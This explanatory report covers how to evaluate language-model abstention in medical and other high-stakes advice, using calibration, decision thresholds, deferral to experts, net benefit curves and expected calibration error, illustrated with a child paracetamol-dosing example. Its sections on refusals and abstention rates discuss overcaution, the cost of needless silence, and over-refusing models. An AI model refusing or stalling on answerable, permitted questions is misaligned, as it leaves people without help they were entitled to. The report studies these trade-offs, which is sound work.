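# When a model should decline to answer: judging abstention in high-stakes advice with calibration, scoring rules and risk–coverage curves

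## What abstention is and what an evaluation must judge

A language model can answer a question or abstain, which means giving no answer, for instance by replying that it does not know. The choice matters most in medicine, law and computer security, where people act on the advice they get and a wrong answer can do far more harm than no answer. Researchers measure how well a model makes this choice in several ways, and which of two models does better can depend on the measure.

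Suppose a parent writes: "My daughter is four and has a fever. How much of the 120 mg per 5 ml paracetamol liquid do I give her?" *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), lists 10 ml (240 mg) for a child of four or five. A model that replies "10 ml" is correct. If it replies "20 ml", it is wrong, and the girl may get a double dose. If it replies "I don't know, please check the leaflet", it has abstained.

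An ordinary accuracy score gives zero to both a wrong dose and an abstention, though only the wrong dose could poison the child. Abstaining can also do harm, because the girl waits for relief and her parent may guess the dose. *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children*, a study at a Saudi emergency department, found that only 24.5% of caregivers had given an accurate dose (acetaminophen is another name for paracetamol). A model that abstains may therefore leave the dose to a caregiver who will get it wrong.

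### What counts as abstention

This report is about epistemic abstention, in which a model declines to answer because its answer would probably be wrong or because no answer would be right. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more broadly as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes behaviour ranging from "I don't know" to self-contradictory replies and refusals on grounds of harm. That definition is too broad for judging advice.

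Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining for lack of knowledge, because the model may know the answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) illustrate the difference with matched example questions in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. In one, the user asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. In another, the user asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. Better knowledge of its own limits would help a model with the first request but not the second, where the decision depends on what the user might do with the tutorial.

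Hedged replies are harder to classify. "Probably 10 ml, but check the label" contains a dose that the parent can act on, so it makes sense to count it as an answer and mark it right or wrong, but not every grader does. Under the grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), a reply to an ambiguous question counts as an abstention if it acknowledges the ambiguity, and the other label is only for a single answer without any disclaimer. A hedged dose could count as an abstention under such a rule. *MARO* (2026), a test of question-answering systems on Korean policy reports, sorts replies into refusals, hedges and answers, after its grading model proved unreliable at judging refusal as yes or no. Two published abstention rates may therefore measure different things.

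A clarifying question ("Which strength is printed on the bottle?") withholds the dose for one turn so that the model can get it right on the next. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded in training for abstaining and also for correctly explaining what prevented an answer. A question or an explanation helps the parent much more than a bare "I don't know", which leaves them to start again somewhere else. A test that checks only whether each single reply contains an answer will miss this difference.

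Deferral is abstention in which the question passes to a named next decision-maker, such as a clinician, lawyer or analyst. A clinic's system that forwards the parent's message to the duty pharmacist defers, whereas a model that closes with "consult a professional" has usually only abstained. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that once somebody else takes over, what matters is the output of the whole system. A fixed penalty for every declined question is then a special case in which the next decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every question, whereas real pharmacists find some questions harder than others.

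### Reasons to abstain

The simplest reason to abstain is that the model does not know the answer. Suppose the parent has supplied everything necessary and the answer is on a public web page. A better model would answer, but this one has not learned the answer or confuses it with another.

Sometimes the user has left out a fact. If the parent's question didn't give the strength of the liquid, a model couldn't work out from medical knowledge which liquid the parent has. The NHS page also lists a "six plus" liquid for children of six and over, with 250 mg in 5 ml. 10 ml of that contains 500 mg, twice the dose listed for a six-year-old.

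In such cases, a model's confidence can be accurate even when it should not answer yet. Suppose nine in ten parents who ask this question have the weaker bottle. "10 ml" is then right nine times in ten, so a confidence of 0.9 is accurate, but the model should still ask which bottle they have, because one short question would remove the risk. Wen and colleagues argue more generally that confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable at all. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) proposes having the model judge whether the information so far is sufficient to single out its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct.

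Some questions have no answer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) counts among them questions that rest on a false premise and questions whose answer depends on personal opinion. A parent who asks how many millilitres of shop-bought paracetamol to give a six-week-old is relying on a false premise. Any number would be wrong, because the NHS's *Who can take paracetamol for children* rules the drug out below two months unless a doctor prescribes it. The useful reply is to reject the premise, which many graders also count as abstention. Whether a three-month-old can take ibuprofen has no single right answer until the parent names a country. According to the Saudi study, New Zealand's formulary allows it from one month and American guidance from six months.

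### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is any number given with an answer that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. It need not be a probability. There are four common ways to get one.

**Stated confidence** is a number that the model itself reports. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and divides that score by 100. This method takes little compute and works with any model, but the scores cluster near the top of the scale. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) collected 15,000 such scores from five small open models, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. They also gave the models the same questions with an option to pass, adding one point for a correct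 answer and subtracting two for a wrong one. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had claimed 90 or more. A model that really had a 90% chance of being right would have averaged 0.7 points by answering and zero by passing.

**P(True)** is a confidence score tested by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. A model proposes an answer and is then given the question and that answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as its next output. The model doesn't have to state a number, but the experimenter needs access to its output probabilities. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding examples improved them, and on short-answer tasks, so did first showing the model several of its own attempts at the question.

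**Agreement between samples.** Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If sixteen of twenty replies give 10 ml, the agreement score for "10 ml" is 0.8. Longer answers need an extra step that groups them by meaning. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that their ten-sample version takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. The method misses errors that a model has learned thoroughly, because the model will repeat them in all twenty replies.

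A classifier can learn to predict whether a model's answer will be right from the numbers its layers produce while it reads the question. Kadavath and colleagues trained an early version called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They sampled thirty answers to each of many trivia questions and trained an added output of the model to predict the share that were correct. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question. P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

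It is unclear what such a classifier detects. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, which is only an indirect sign of whether they are correct. They then looked for the earliest layer at which the classifier worked. In nine of eleven factual-recall settings, the classifier at that layer did no better than one that saw only the words of the question, so it may have learned which questions look hard.

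The four signals are not interchangeable. In the same experiments, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the internal classifier was 0.086, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals on fifty graduate-level science questions. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but fifty questions are too few to show a real difference between them. According to the study, none of the three is reliable enough to govern abstention alone. A finding that a model "knows what it doesn't know" applies only to the signal and the kind of question tested.

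### Coverage and selective risk

A score becomes a decision once somebody sets a cutoff: the model answers when its confidence reaches the cutoff and abstains below it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this arrangement selective classification and described the trade at its centre, fewer answers for higher accuracy. In the notation of Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, one function F produces the answer to a question x, and a second function g equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities describe the result on a set of questions:

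coverage = number answered / number of questions

selective risk = number answered wrongly / number answered

If a hundred parents write in and the model answers sixty of them, three wrongly, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 5%. A model that never answers has a coverage of 0, and its selective risk is zero divided by zero, which is undefined and should not be recorded as a perfect score.

Three invented models will illustrate the measures. Each answers the same ten questions and gets seven right, and they differ only in the confidence they state.

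| Model | On its seven correct answers | On its three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 every time | 0.7 every time |
| B | 0.99 every time | 0.95 every time |
| C | 0.8 on four, 0.6 on three | 0.8 on one, 0.6 on two |

When all three answer every question, each has 100% coverage and 30% selective risk, and their answers are indistinguishable.

### Why an abstention rate is not enough

Suppose any one of these models declines three of its ten questions, an abstention rate of 30%. Its selective risk depends on which three it declines. If it declines the three it would have got wrong, its selective risk falls to zero. If it declines three it would have got right, four correct answers and three wrong ones remain, and its selective risk rises to 43%, compared with 30% if it had answered all ten.

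Real models come close to this. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. A mathematics problem counted as within a model's ability if at least one of five attempts succeeded. One trained model made the right decision on only 79.0% of the problems, even though the share it chose to solve itself (82.4%) nearly matched the share within its ability (81.8%). It would have been right on 81.8% if it had never delegated, so the close match between the two shares is weak evidence that it knew which problems it could solve.

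In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an explicit option to abstain. Every question came in two versions, one that included the correct answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. When the correct answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The models thus differed mostly in how willing they were to answer at all, and whether a correct answer was available had little effect.

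It would be hasty to call Astra overcautious, all the same. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct option is present, yet a model that would have picked a wrong option does well to abstain. Astra was also right in 54% of the answers it did give across both versions, against 26% to 38% for the other seven. (Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the "correct" options may not be.)

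The abstention rate also depends on the wording of the conversation, so a single rate describes a model under only one phrasing. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model abstained 41.3 points more often when the evidence was neutral and the user insisted on a claim, and another abstained 31.9 points less often when the assistant had earlier made a confident statement. Some of the rise may be an artefact of the scoring, which counted "I cannot confirm that" as abstaining.

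### What to judge instead

An evaluation has to judge three things. The first is calibration, or whether the model's confidence is accurate. About 80% of the answers a model gives with 0.8 confidence should be correct. Models A and C are calibrated on their ten questions, but B is not, because it gives 0.95 confidence to answers that are all wrong.

Ranking, or discrimination, is a separate ability. B ranks its answers perfectly, scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, so a cutoff of 0.97 would remove all the errors and no correct answers. A scores every answer 0.7, so its scores give no basis for withholding one answer rather than another.

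An evaluation must also judge whether the decision to answer or abstain suits the stakes. Suppose C gives the parent a dose with a confidence of 0.8, and that figure is accurate. That would be enough for a pub quiz, but for a four-year-old with a pharmacy nearby, a one-in-five chance of the wrong dose is a good reason to abstain. C's confidence alone can't settle whether it should answer, because that also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and what the parent would do without the advice.

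## When answering is worth the risk

Whether model C should give the parent a dose at a confidence of 0.8 becomes a matter of arithmetic once somebody puts a number on each outcome. Let a correct answer be worth V and a wrong one cost W. Let A be the value of abstaining, which is negative if silence does harm. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering is worth, on average,

pV − (1 − p)W

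The model should answer if this exceeds A. Rearranging gives the decision rule:

answer when p > (A + W) / (V + W)

The fraction on the right is the threshold, t. It lies between 0 and 1 as long as a correct answer is better than abstaining and abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A wrong answer is worse than abstaining by A + W, and a correct answer is better by V − A. Dividing the first difference by the second gives the error penalty L, the number of points a wrong answer loses on a scale where a correct one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. The threshold is then t = L/(1 + L), or equivalently L = t/(1 − t). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer when its probability of being correct is above 0.75, and with a penalty of 9, when it is above 0.9.

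C. K. Chow worked out a version of this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections (abstentions) in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and c to a rejection. Putting V = 0, W = 1 and A = −c into the fraction gives t = 1 − c. If c = 0.05, the machine should reject any character it is no more than 95% sure of. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form and lets c vary between inputs. That matters for advice, because going without an answer harms some people far more than others.

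The formula works only if p is the true probability that the answer is correct. If a model's confidence scores are too high, the same threshold will let more wrong answers through.

### Three cases

For the paracetamol question, suppose the right dose is worth 1 and a wrong one −19, and that a parent who gets no answer reads the leaflet, so A = 0. The threshold is then 19/20, or 0.95. C's 0.8 is well below that, and answering would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3 on average, so C should abstain.

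Suppose a man writes that one side of his face has gone numb and asks what to do. If the model doesn't answer, he will wait at home, which is nearly as bad as following wrong advice. Let a right answer be worth V = 1, a wrong answer −W = −4, and no answer A = −3. The model should then answer if its chance of being right is above (−3 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 0.2. An answer with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 4 = −2.5. This is better than −3, so the model should answer even though it is probably wrong.

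If the parent in the fever example writes to a clinic instead, a pharmacist who gets 98% of such questions right can take over. The delay lowers the score by 0.1, so passing the question on has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.02 × 19 − 0.1 = 0.5. The threshold for answering rises to (0.5 + 19)/20 = 0.975. A model that is 96% sure should therefore pass the question to this pharmacist, though it should answer if the alternative is the leaflet.

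Silence can also lead somewhere much worse than the leaflet. If the parent will guess, and is right as often as the caregivers in the Saudi study (24.5%), abstaining is worth 0.245 − 0.755 × 19 = −14.1. The threshold then drops to 0.245, which is simply the parent's own chance of getting it right. (An inaccurate dose need not be a dangerous one, so a realistic threshold would be higher.)

Declining to answer therefore has a downside, and its size depends on what happens next. Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, make a similar argument about a system that drafts clinical guidelines. If it abstains too readily, it could hold back well-supported recommendations and delay care, so they want evaluators to count the valid recommendations it withholds as well as the weak ones it issues. In legal work, the value of abstaining also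 depends on a lawyer's duties to the client, and in security work, it depends on what an attacker does in the meantime.

A model that applies one threshold to everything will get some of these cases wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated the threshold of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from its choices. The model abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, which corresponds to an error penalty of about 3.3. That threshold is too low for the dose and far too high for the man with the numb face.

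### Handing the question to someone else

The pharmacist's 98% is only an average over easy and hard questions. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) accounted for the next decision-maker's performance on each case and called the approach learning to defer. Their model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS. The system incurs the model's loss on a case if the model predicts, and the person's loss if it passes. Training minimises the total loss, so the model learns to pass where the person is likely to do better.

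Whether a model should answer or defer to a doctor depends on how well the doctor would do, as well as on the model's own confidence. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising such tumours, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. On illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its own uncertainty suggests. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients, that is a reason for the model to defer less often for that group.

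Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a simple form of the rule. Let p be the model's probability of being right on the case at hand, and q the person's. If all errors are equally harmful, the best policy is to defer whenever p is no higher than q. If handing over the case also does harm, the model should defer only when p is no higher than q minus that harm, measured as a fraction of the harm from an error. In the pharmacist case, a right and a wrong dose are 20 points apart and the delay loses 0.1 points, which is equivalent to 0.1/20 = 0.005 in probability. The pharmacist's q is 0.98, so the model should defer only when p is at or below 0.98 − 0.005 = 0.975.

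Mozannar and Sontag train the predictor and the deferral decision together. They add "defer" as one more label the model can output, and training rewards that label whenever the expert was right. An alternative is to train the model on its own, estimate how likely the model and the expert each are to be right, and give every case to whichever scores higher. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. Suppose the cases fall into two groups and the expert handles the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained on all the cases will fit a compromise between the groups and may predict poorly for both. Fitting it to the smaller group alone would work better, because the expert can handle the rest.

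*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the approach to several experts, human or machine, each with its own penalty for deferral. This is useful in a clinic, which may have several people to choose from. Abstaining without deferring should remain an option. If the pharmacist were right only 90% of the time, deferring would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 − 0.1 = −1.1, which is worse than sending the parent to the leaflet. With these numbers, deferring is better only if the pharmacist is right more than 95.5% of the time.

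A Korean study of child counselling shows how much the benefit of passing cases to a person depends on that person's accuracy. Moon, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, built a system in which a language model reads a counselling conversation and marks each of four kinds of abuse as present or absent. A case counts as right only if all four marks are right. The researchers tried cutoffs that sent more and more of the 321 test cases to a counsellor, starting with those where the model was least certain. They computed the accuracy of the whole system assuming counsellors were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time.

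| Share of cases deferred | Counsellors 100% right | Counsellors 90% right | Counsellors 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| 6% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| 37% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 91.3% |
| 56% | 100% | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

When counsellors are right 80% of the time, a system that defers 56% of its cases does worse than one that never defers. Comparing p with q explains why. The published totals imply that the model was right on about 12 of the 20 cases it was least sure of, while a counsellor would be right on 16. Raising the deferral rate from 37% to 56% hands over another 61 cases, of which the model had about 57 right and a counsellor would get about 49 right.

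Moon and colleagues assumed these accuracy levels rather than measuring counsellors' accuracy, and they applied each level equally to easy and hard cases. Real counsellors probably do worse on the cases that a model finds hard, which would shrink the gain from deferring even the first 6%.

### When reviewers are short of time

South Korean child counsellors handled an average of 76 cases a month in 2020, according to Moon and colleagues, while their American counterparts averaged 15 in 2021. A service that busy tends to decide how often a model should abstain by how many questions its reviewers can check, say twenty in every hundred, rather than by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of declining.

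Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that three different goals lead to the same kind of policy. The first is to minimise total loss, given a known penalty for abstaining. The second is to minimise selective risk while reaching a required coverage, and the third is to maximise coverage while keeping selective risk under a limit. Under all three, a model should answer when the expected loss on a question is below some cutoff and abstain when it is above. The goals differ in where they put the cutoff and in how they treat questions that fall exactly on it, where the best policy may have to choose at random. For example, Model C gives five of its ten answers the same score, 0.6. If a reviewer has time for only three questions, C can do no better than pick three of those five at random. Its selective risk on the seven it keeps will average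 about 26%, down from 30%.

A limit on review capacity sets a threshold for answering, which implies an error penalty even if nobody chose one. If a clinic has so few reviewers that the model must answer every question on which its confidence is above 0.7, the clinic is using an error penalty of 2.3, which it may find much too low for children's doses. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) deliberately sets its cutoffs from limits on the reject rate, because users often cannot specify the penalties.

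The proof by Franc and colleagues does not account for the reviewer's skill. If reviewers are better at some questions than at others, they should spend their time on the questions where q exceeds p by the most, and sorting the queue by the model's confidence alone will not identify those questions. Sorting also requires confidence scores that vary. Polyglot-Ko-5.8B, one of the models that Moon and colleagues tested, gave so many cases the maximum confidence score that even the strictest cutoff sent only 21% of cases to a counsellor.

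### How people respond to silence and doubt

The calculations so far assume that people follow the model's answers and accept its refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to refusals. They showed 599 people in the United States eighteen questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct and others wrong, and most groups also saw some refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Wrong answers came in between, even though participants rated them less accurate than the correct ones.

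When two of the eighteen replies were refusals, giving a reason for them, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals only from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, giving a reason made no reliable difference. Participants also rated the system's other answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They were not asking their own questions and the answers had no consequences for them, so a worried parent might judge differently. Still, a developer who tunes a model on satisfaction ratings should expect it to guess more.

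*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured how abstention affects whether people follow an AI's advice, rather than how much they like the AI. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The researchers chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice equal, so any difference came from the experience of having a selective adviser. Participants who thought themselves knowledgeable accepted a larger share of the advice they received when the AI was selective, while the others tended to accept less. The researchers attribute this difference to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgement, which abstentions seem to reduce only for self-described experts. If the pattern carries over to medicine, abstaining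 on one question raises the value of answering the next for a nurse who feels knowledgeable and lowers it for an anxious parent who does not.

A model can also answer while expressing doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) showed people the opening words of an AI's reply to a geography question, such as "It is most likely", and asked whether they would use the response or look the answer up later. In every language tested, people relied more on strongly worded openings than on weak or moderate ones. Nahar and colleagues review earlier work which found that "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in an answer and their reliance on it. When a hedge prompts people to check, fewer of them act on a wrong answer, which reduces W and so lowers the threshold for answering.

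The person who takes over may be less cautious than the calculation assumes. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could always decline to answer, but they did so far less often when AI advice was available. Offering money for accuracy did not restore their caution, and access to the advice nearly doubled their confidence. A pharmacist who sees the model's tentative dose alongside the question might therefore be a weaker check than one who sees only the question, though this is an inference from general experiments that did not study pharmacists specifically.

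### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians have long faced a similar problem with tests for disease, where a positive result can lead to needless treatment and a negative one to a missed illness. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, started from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because that figure reveals how the patient weighs the two errors. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the method with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so nine needless biopsies weigh as much as one cancer found. Net benefit uses those odds to put both on one scale:

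net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

In their invented example, 10 men in every 100 have a dangerous cancer, and a test flags 4 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. At a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is (4 − 9 × 1/9)/100 = 0.03, which is equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Doing a biopsy on every man has a net benefit of (10 − 90 × 1/9)/100 = 0, the same as doing none. A decision curve plots the net benefit of the test and of these two policies over a range of thresholds.

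The method carries over to advice if "treat" means "give the answer" and "has the disease" means "the answer is correct". A false positive is then a wrong answer that reaches the user, and its weight, t/(1 − t), is the error penalty L. Net benefit becomes the measure that this report calls utility at t:

utility at t = (number correct − L × number wrong) / number of questions

A policy that never answers, the always-abstain baseline, scores 0 at every threshold. This score is only a reference point and doesn't mean silence is harmless, because the threshold t already accounts for the harm of not answering. In the emergency case, t = 0.2, so L = 0.25. Compared with waiting at home, a correct answer gains four times as much as a wrong one loses.

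*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the same score by 1 − t, so a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Utility then equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − t). A model therefore scores higher than one that always abstains only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds t.

Here is how the three example models do when each answers only if its stated confidence exceeds the threshold.

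| Threshold t | Error penalty L | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 0.975 | 39 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all three models answer everything. At 0.75, A answers nothing, and C gives only the five answers in which its confidence is 0.8. Four of them are correct, so C's average score is (4 − 3)/10 = 0.1. B's confidence is inflated, so it still answers everything at 0.75 and at 0.9, where it loses 27 points for its three errors and gains only 7 for its correct answers. The 0.975 threshold happens to fall between B's two confidence levels, so B withholds its three wrong answers, gives the rest, and scores highest of the three.

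Good ranking does not guarantee good decisions. Vickers and colleagues show this by dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk hears 4% and turns down a biopsy he would otherwise have wanted.

### Whose costs?

One objection is that nobody knows V, W and A. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, says that the profit and loss in these formulas are "unknown in most applications" and impossible to measure. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may not share a unit. The harm of poisoning a child, for example, is hard to express in minutes of a pharmacist's time. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of loss to profit as typically subjective, and different for each clinician and each patient.

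Wrong advice and silence also affect each party differently. The man with the numb face suffers from wrong advice and from waiting. A developer may expect blame for bad advice but little for silence. If the developer treats silence as harmless (A = 0), the confidence threshold for answering the man rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and at any confidence in between, the developer prefers silence while the man needs an answer. An insurer that pays for both needless ambulances and late treatment could set a third threshold.

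Defenders of decision curves reply that evaluators should report results over a range of thresholds, so that readers can look up their own. Vickers and colleagues add that a decision always needs some threshold, because a predicted risk of 40% is no help if no one can say whether that is high or low. But people don't have to agree on an exact threshold. In the biopsy example, they plot thresholds only up to 20%, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Their prediction model does best throughout that range except below 2 or 3%, so doctors with quite different attitudes can agree to use it. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests finding a plausible exchange rate between benefit and harm by asking about common medical practice. For language models, Terven and colleagues report utility at several thresholds between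 0.60 and 0.95.

This reply works when one model wins across the whole range of plausible thresholds. When the curves cross, a hospital comparing the models still needs to know its own threshold, since C beats B at 0.75 and B beats C at 0.975. Averaging the scores only hides that choice, because the winner depends on which thresholds are included. Over the four rows of the table, C averages 0.13 and B averages −0.28, but without the 0.9 row, B averages 0.30 and C averages 0.17.

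Reporting a range also doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others. "11 ml" and "100 ml" are both wrong answers to the parent's question, and each loses L points, although only the second is likely to put the girl in hospital. Nor does a range account for silence doing more harm on some questions than on others. A test that mixes dose questions with emergencies needs a separate threshold for each question, which a curve that applies one threshold at a time to the whole set cannot provide.

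A published risk–coverage curve also doesn't determine who chooses the cutoff for answering. The developer or the clinic usually sets it, sometimes by writing a threshold into the model's prompt, and a man asking about his numb face has no way of knowing whether it is 0.2 or 0.8.

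## Calibration and what it leaves out

The thresholds in the last section assume that a model's confidence is calibrated. To define this exactly, let c be the model's confidence in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that its confidence takes,

P(Y = 1 | c = v) = v

The left side is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence v, so calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer about a paracetamol dose is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows whether 0.8 was the right confidence.

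### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, an evaluator needs questions with known answers. The evaluator sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and calculates the mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the mean confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

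Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between share correct and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Here is the calculation for the three example models, with a separate bin for each confidence value.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
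|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.95 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| C | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

A and C have an ECE of 0, and B has an ECE of 0.292. A is perfectly calibrated by this measure, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure that ability with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for A, which is no better than chance, 0.62 for C, and a perfect 1 for B.

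Some real models come close to A. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had eleven small open models take two multiple-choice tests and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. On grade-school science, Gemma 3 12B was right 89.2% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. To keep such uninformative scores from looking strong, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats ECE as a secondary measure and relies mainly on proper scoring rules.

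### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on how the confidence values are binned. With ten equal bins, both of B's confidence values fall into the top one, where the mean confidence is 0.978 and the share correct is 0.7, so B's ECE drops from 0.292 to 0.278. The effect can be much larger. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with a confidence of 0.91 and gets them all right, and another 50 with a confidence of 0.99 and gets 45 right. In a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.95 and 95% of the answers are correct, so the ECE is zero. If each half has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.09 in both, so the ECE is 0.09. A clinic that withholds answers with a confidence below 0.95 would withhold the 50 correct answers and pass on the 50 that include five errors.

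Narrower bins would reveal this, but they contain fewer answers, so chance variation can look like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.7, the share correct can be 0.6 or 0.8 but not 0.7. The gap between confidence and the share correct averages 0.17 in such a bin, compared with about 0.016 in a bin of 500 answers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the usual estimate overstates the error within a given set of bins, possibly by different amounts for different models. A small difference in ECE between two models may therefore not reflect a real difference in calibration. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the number of test questions, so no fixed number suits every test.

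For high-stakes advice, the averaging is probably the ECE's worst defect. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 980 of 1,000 questions, all with confidence below 0.9. On the other 20, its confidence is 0.99 and it gets half of them wrong. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.49, or about 0.01, which looks excellent. But in the clinic with the good pharmacist, where the threshold was 0.975, the model would answer only those 20 questions and get half of them wrong. A high threshold restricts a model to its most confident answers, which may carry very little weight in the average. An evaluator should also report how many answers lie above the threshold and how many of those are wrong.

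### Calibration for someone who applies a threshold

Several groups of theorists have tried to define calibration by its consequences, asking how much people lose if they trust the scores.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a model decision-calibrated for a group of users if its probabilities correctly predict the average loss from their decisions. This guarantees that each user does at least as well, on average, by acting on the probabilities as by following the rule of any other user in the group, and that the user knows the average loss in advance. Zhao and colleagues prove that for people who choose between giving an answer and saying "I don't know", as in Chow's rule, decision calibration is the same as ordinary calibration of the model's confidence in its top answer.

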